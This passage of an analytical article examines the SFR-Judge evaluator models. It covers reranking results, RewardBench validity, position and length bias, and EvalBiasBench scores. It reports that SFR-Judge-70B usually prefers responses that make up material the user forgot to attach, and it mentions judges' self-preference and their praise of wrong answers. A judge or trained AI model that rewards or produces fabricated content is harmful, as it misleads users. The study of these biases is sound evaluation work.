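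The programming results are especially hard to reconcile with RewardBench, where SFR-Judge-70B scored 97.6 in Reasoning. No judge reliably improved the generated programs, and most made them worse on average. Picking a correct program over one with a planted bug is evidently easier than finding the best of ten attempts by the same model. Judges helped most with instruction following and, less consistently, with mathematics.

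In beam search, the judge evaluates answers earlier, while they are still incomplete. The model writes ten possible versions of the next line, the judge keeps five, and the model continues each of them in two ways, which makes ten again. SFR-Judge-70B scored 0.138. A process reward model with only 7 billion parameters, trained specifically to score the steps of a solution, did better with 0.195. SFR-Judge was trained only on complete responses.

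### Accurate critiques that did not help

In the refinement task, the model that wrote an answer receives the judge's score and critique and revises the answer, up to nine times. The judge then picks the best version. Zhou and colleagues calculate two ratios, dividing the resulting performance by that of the greedy answer and by that of ordinary reranking, and keep the lower one. A ratio above 1 would mean refinement beat both alternatives. All three SFR-Judge models scored below 1, as did every other judge in the test.

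SFR-Judge's critiques scored well for accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave each model questions with answers, and asked it to say whether each answer was correct and explain why. They scored the resulting critiques with MetaCritique, a method in which GPT-4 breaks a critique into simple statements and checks each one. Precision, the share of statements that passed, was 93.1% for SFR-Judge-70B, 89.2% for SFR-Judge-12B and 83.0% for SFR-Judge-8B. Critiques written by people scored 83.2%.

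These results are compatible because a critique can be accurate without mentioning the mistake that matters. MetaCritique's recall score measures how much of a GPT-4 reference critique the judge's critique covers. SFR-Judge-70B scored 70.5% on recall, well below its precision. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 refinements from JETTS and found cases where judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow. They also found cases where judges overemphasized small stylistic faults in correct answers, which sometimes led to revisions that made the answers wrong.

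Rewriting did help in the AlpacaEval experiment, but there a 70B model rewrote an 8B model's weakest responses, and the results served as training data. In JETTS, the original model had to find a better answer itself, using only the critique.

### What a RewardBench score predicts

Developers who choose a reward model by its RewardBench score expect a higher-scoring one to produce a better language model when used in training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this with nine leading reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores for these responses to make a separate set of preference pairs, then trained a copy of Llama on each set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

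Among these reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. The model trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 93.8 on RewardBench, had an Arena score of 1173, no better than the original Llama's 1178. The model trained with Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which scored 89.4 on RewardBench, reached 1200. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so chance does not readily explain the 27-point gap between the two trained models.

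The experiment means that small differences near the top of RewardBench, such as the 0.6 points between SFR-Judge-70B and Skywork-Critic-70B, are weak evidence of which judge would train a better model. A reward model's accuracy in predicting human votes was a better guide. SFR-Judge was not among the nine models tested, and the experiment used one base model and one training method. It does not show that a high RewardBench score is harmful, or that a very low one would do no damage.

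Several of RewardBench's original developers have since built a harder version, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. GPT-4o fell from 86.7 on the original benchmark to 64.9 on the new one, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B from 93.8 to 75.8. The highest score in the 2025 paper was 77.2, by a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Scores have risen since then. In the comparison in *Skill-RM* (June 2026), Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came second with 84.1.

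Scores on the new benchmark are a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished answers. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the scores and the quality of the answers that the reward models picked out of 16. The scores were less useful for predicting results in training with the reinforcement learning method PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results, while some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. SFR-Judge, whose weights remain unreleased, does not appear in the paper's table of leading models.

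## Position bias, length bias and other errors of judgement

A judge is biased if something other than the quality of the responses regularly affects its verdict. The best-known example is position bias, a tendency to favour the response in a particular place, usually the first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that popularized judge models, reported strong position bias in every judge it tested. Only GPT-4 gave the same verdict in more than 60% of cases when the two answers were swapped.

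### How often the order changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues ran each pairwise benchmark other than RewardBench twice, once with the responses in each order, and measured how often a judge gave the same verdict both times. The table gives this share, called order consistency, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Judge | Order consistency |
|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-70B | 91.41% |
| SFR-Judge-12B | 90.11% |
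| Skywork-Critic-70B | 89.16% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 89.00% |
| Self-taught Evaluator (70B) | 84.42% |
| GPT-4o | 79.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (no judge training) | 71.91% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct (no judge training) | 69.26% |

SFR-Judge-70B changes about one verdict in twelve when the two answers are swapped. GPT-4o changes one in five, and the untrained 8B model more than one in four. A developer who always lists the new model's answer first could get a misleading result. Running every comparison in both orders shows which verdicts depend on the order, but it doubles the number of evaluations.

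SFR-Judge's improvement over the untrained models is convincing because Wang and colleagues ran both without randomness. But they ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, so some of its verdicts might have changed even with the responses in the same order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini changed about 14% of their verdicts on identical repeat runs at a temperature of 1.0. SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o may therefore be partly due to the difference in temperature.

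However, removing the randomness does not remove position bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but was among the most position-biased judges. Order consistency does not guarantee accuracy either, because a judge that always picked the longer response would be 100% consistent.

Order matters more when the responses are close in quality. For a test called SAGE, Feng, Wang and colleagues (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair in both orders. Six models of different ability wrote the answers for the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 general-purpose models, gave conflicting verdicts on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones.

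Feng and colleagues did not test SFR-Judge, but they tested Skywork-Critic-8B, which has the same starting model as SFR-Judge-8B. Skywork-Critic-8B's judgements were inconsistent on 44.0% of the hard pairs, compared with 14.2% in Wang and colleagues' test. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because SAGE also allows ties, which give a judge another way to be inconsistent. Still, SFR-Judge-8B would probably also be much less consistent on pairs like these, which resemble the pairs a judge compares when reranking one model's answers, as in JETTS.

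Recent studies disagree about whether position bias is still a problem. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, called it negligible in five general-purpose models. The study tested them on pairs of identical responses and found a net preference for the first one of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a judge that recognizes identical texts and declares a tie can still be swayed by order when the texts differ. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, used different responses and found that judges on average favoured the first one on every criterion and in every language. Their order consistency was only 62% to 70%, depending on the criterion.

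### The six biases in EvalBiasBench

Position bias can affect any pair of responses, but other biases depend on what the responses contain. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built EvalBiasBench to test six of these. They examined pairs that judges had got wrong, guessed at the cause and tested judges on more examples of the same kind. They accepted a bias as real if most judges kept failing. In each test pair, one response is correct and the other contains both an error and a feature that judges tend to prefer.

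The examples for length and concreteness come from the test itself. The others illustrate its definitions.

| Bias | Pairs | Example of the tempting wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | A long pirate adventure that omits the two words the user asked for |
| Concreteness | 14 | A claim that a 2019 study found exercise can even cure mental health problems |
| Empty reference | 13 | A summary of an article that the user forgot to attach |
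| Content continuation | 12 | The next paragraph of a story that the user wanted proofread |
| Nested instruction | 12 | An answer to a question that the user wanted translated |
| Familiar knowledge | 12 | The usual form of a proverb when the user asked for a new ending |

Park and colleagues found that length began to mislead a judge when the wrong response was more than twice as long as the correct one. In the other five categories, they kept the lengths within that limit so that they could measure each bias separately.

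There are 80 pairs in all. Wang and colleagues reported percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct verdicts:

| Category | SFR-Judge-70B | SFR-Judge-12B | SFR-Judge-8B | Skywork-Critic-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (17) | 16 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 10 |
| Concreteness (14) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Empty reference (13) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 10 |
| Content continuation (12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
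| Nested instruction (12) | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Familiar knowledge (12) | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| **Overall** | **85.0%** | **82.5%** | **85.0%** | **92.5%** | **76.25%** |

Self-taught Evaluator (90.0%) and Park and colleagues' own 8B judge (87.5%) also beat SFR-Judge. But SFR-Judge-70B trails only because of the empty-reference pairs. It got 63 of the other 67 pairs right, more than Skywork-Critic-70B (61), Self-taught Evaluator (60) or Park and colleagues' judge (58).

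SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o is less secure. When Park and colleagues tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, it scored 86.9%, higher than any SFR-Judge model. They used a different prompt and counted the verdicts in both orders, whereas Wang and colleagues reported the better of two runs. GPT-4o's two scores differ by more than ten points, which is more than SFR-Judge-70B's lead over it in Wang and colleagues' test.

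SFR-Judge was trained partly on OffsetBias, a set of 8,504 response pairs that Park and colleagues made to counteract judges' biases. For some pairs, GPT-4 answered a similar but different question, which produced a polished response that was off the point. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate fault, such as a false statement. The test uses different pairs, but training on these teaches a judge to reject the same kind of attractive wrong answer. Wang and colleagues similarly note that the training methods of two rivals, Skywork-Critic and Self-taught Evaluator, closely resemble the way EvalBiasBench was built.

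The test also calls for caution because it is small. A single pair changes the overall score by 1.25 points and the empty-reference score by almost eight. Park and colleagues recommend it only as a supporting benchmark, because people wrote some of the deceptive responses and real models may not produce similar ones.

### Invented answers to incomplete requests

If a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the article, a good response asks for it. In eight of the 13 response pairs of this kind, SFR-Judge-70B chose the response that made up the missing material. Its score of 38.46% is below the 50% expected from guessing. Using a judge with this fault as a reward model would be risky, because it could train another model to make things up.

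The 8B model's score fell from 69.23% before judge training to 53.85% after it, but this is a drop from nine correct verdicts to seven, which is weak evidence that the training did harm. The published figures for the untrained model also contain a mistake somewhere, because its category scores add up to 56 correct verdicts while its overall score of 66.25% implies 53. The evidence for a fall does not rest on those figures alone, since the score also dropped from ten correct verdicts to eight with each of two other prompts. The 12B model improved, from four correct verdicts to six with the main prompt. Wang and colleagues give no such comparison for the 70B model.

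Park and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence that training can cause this fault. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ordinary preference data and tested it on the 13 pairs in both orders. Its score for empty references fell from 61.5% to 34.6%, even though its overall score rose. When they added OffsetBias to the training data, the score for empty references reached 92.3%.

SFR-Judge did not get the same benefit from OffsetBias. One possible reason is that the 8,504 pairs made up over a tenth of the pairwise comparisons in Park and colleagues' training data, but probably a much smaller part of SFR-Judge's 680,000 preference pairs. Most preference data may also contain few cases in which the best response is to ask for more information.

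### What reduced the biases

Telling a judge not to be biased takes fewer resources than training it. Wang and colleagues tried three prompts on the untrained 8B and 12B models. On EvalBiasBench, all three warned against being influenced by the order or length of the responses.

The pros-and-cons prompt, which the team also used on the two e-mails, worked best of the three for the untrained 8B model. The model scored 75.0% on EvalBiasBench with an order consistency of 73.67%. SFR-Judge-8B scored 86.25% and 88.77% with the same prompt, so prompting left a large gap, especially in order consistency. The experiment does not show how much the warnings helped, because it included no version of the EvalBiasBench prompt without them.

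More elaborate procedures can help stronger models. Soumik compared nine strategies, including one in which the judge scores five criteria, reasons step by step and repeats the comparison in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. On 400 comparisons with human labels, this strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Feng and colleagues had a model write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%.

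The choice of rejected evaluations in DPO also affected the results. While developing SFR-Judge, Wang and colleagues trained two 8B judges on preferred evaluations from the 70B teacher model. The rejected evaluations came from the same teacher for one judge and from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the other. Those from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were supposed to be easier to tell apart from the preferred ones.

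| Measure | Rejected outputs from the 70B model | Rejected outputs from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Order consistency | 85.94% | 80.70% |
| Pairwise accuracy | 78.83% | 77.56% |
| Single rating (correlation) | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Classification accuracy | 85.48% | 84.54% |

The gain in order consistency was about four times the gain in accuracy. A plausible explanation is that evaluations by two different models also differ in style, so a judge can learn to tell them apart without learning much about the responses. If one model writes both, the verdict and reasoning are more useful for telling them apart. Each kind of training was run only once, but the result supports the team's decision to use the 70B teacher for both.

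*FairJudge* targets bias more directly. Its DPO stage trains the judge on versions of the same comparison that differ in order, length or format, so that it learns to ignore these differences.

### Formatting, length and related models

EvalBiasBench does not cover formatting. Park and colleagues suspected that judges preferred bullet points, but dropped the idea because most of their judges did not consistently fail on such examples. Soumik's results suggest that formatting deserves a test of its own. The five judges compared responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple way of adding headings, lists and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose:

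| Judge | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean that the judge chose Markdown 88% of the time. The judges might have chosen Markdown because it is easier to read, so Soumik ran a small check in which two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in at least 73% of the same pairs.

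Soumik did not test SFR-Judge. The most closely related model in the study is Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the model from which Salesforce made SFR-Judge-70B. Training as a judge could have weakened or strengthened the model's bias toward formatting.

A good score for length in EvalBiasBench does not rule out length bias either, because the longer response in those pairs is wrong and a judge can choose correctly by noticing the error. Soumik also tested pairs in which one response was about 2.8 times as long but no better. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer one by 0.44 on the same scale, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. SFR-Judge-70B's 16 correct verdicts out of 17 do not show which response it would favour when both are equally good.

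Another omission is self-preference, the tendency of a judge to favour its own text. This is harder to measure, because a strong model's responses may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's verdicts on its own responses with reference verdicts, and finds self-preference even in models trained for reasoning. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model for SFR-Judge-8B, was slightly biased against its own text. This gives no strong reason to expect SFR-Judge to favour Llama models, but a developer using it to compare Llama with other families would need to check.

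A judge's ratings can also contradict its comparisons. GPT-5-Chat's separate scores for two answers agreed with its direct comparison 77.7% of the time on SAGE's easy pairs, but only 41.5% of the time on the hard pairs. Salesforce offers SFR-Judge for both rating and comparison, but Wang and colleagues evaluated the two tasks on different benchmarks. *FairJudge* includes a final stage of training that rewards agreement between ratings and comparisons.

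### Judging newer models' responses

A judge may also become less accurate as the models it evaluates improve. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with olympiad-style mathematics problems, the nine judges trained on older solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on newer ones. A pair counted as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Three of the nine were trained with the combination of SFT and DPO used for SFR-Judge. Training on newer solutions instead raised accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

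A judge can be updated without becoming much worse at evaluating older models. Judges trained on newer responses scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on the older responses than judges trained on the older ones. Judges also did worse on questions that were not in their training data.

SFR-Judge was not among these judges, and the problems had checkable answers, so the drop may differ in size on open-ended chat, which makes up much of SFR-Judge's work. The drop is still a concern for a judge released in 2024, because the responses it would evaluate today come from much stronger models than the responses in its training data did.
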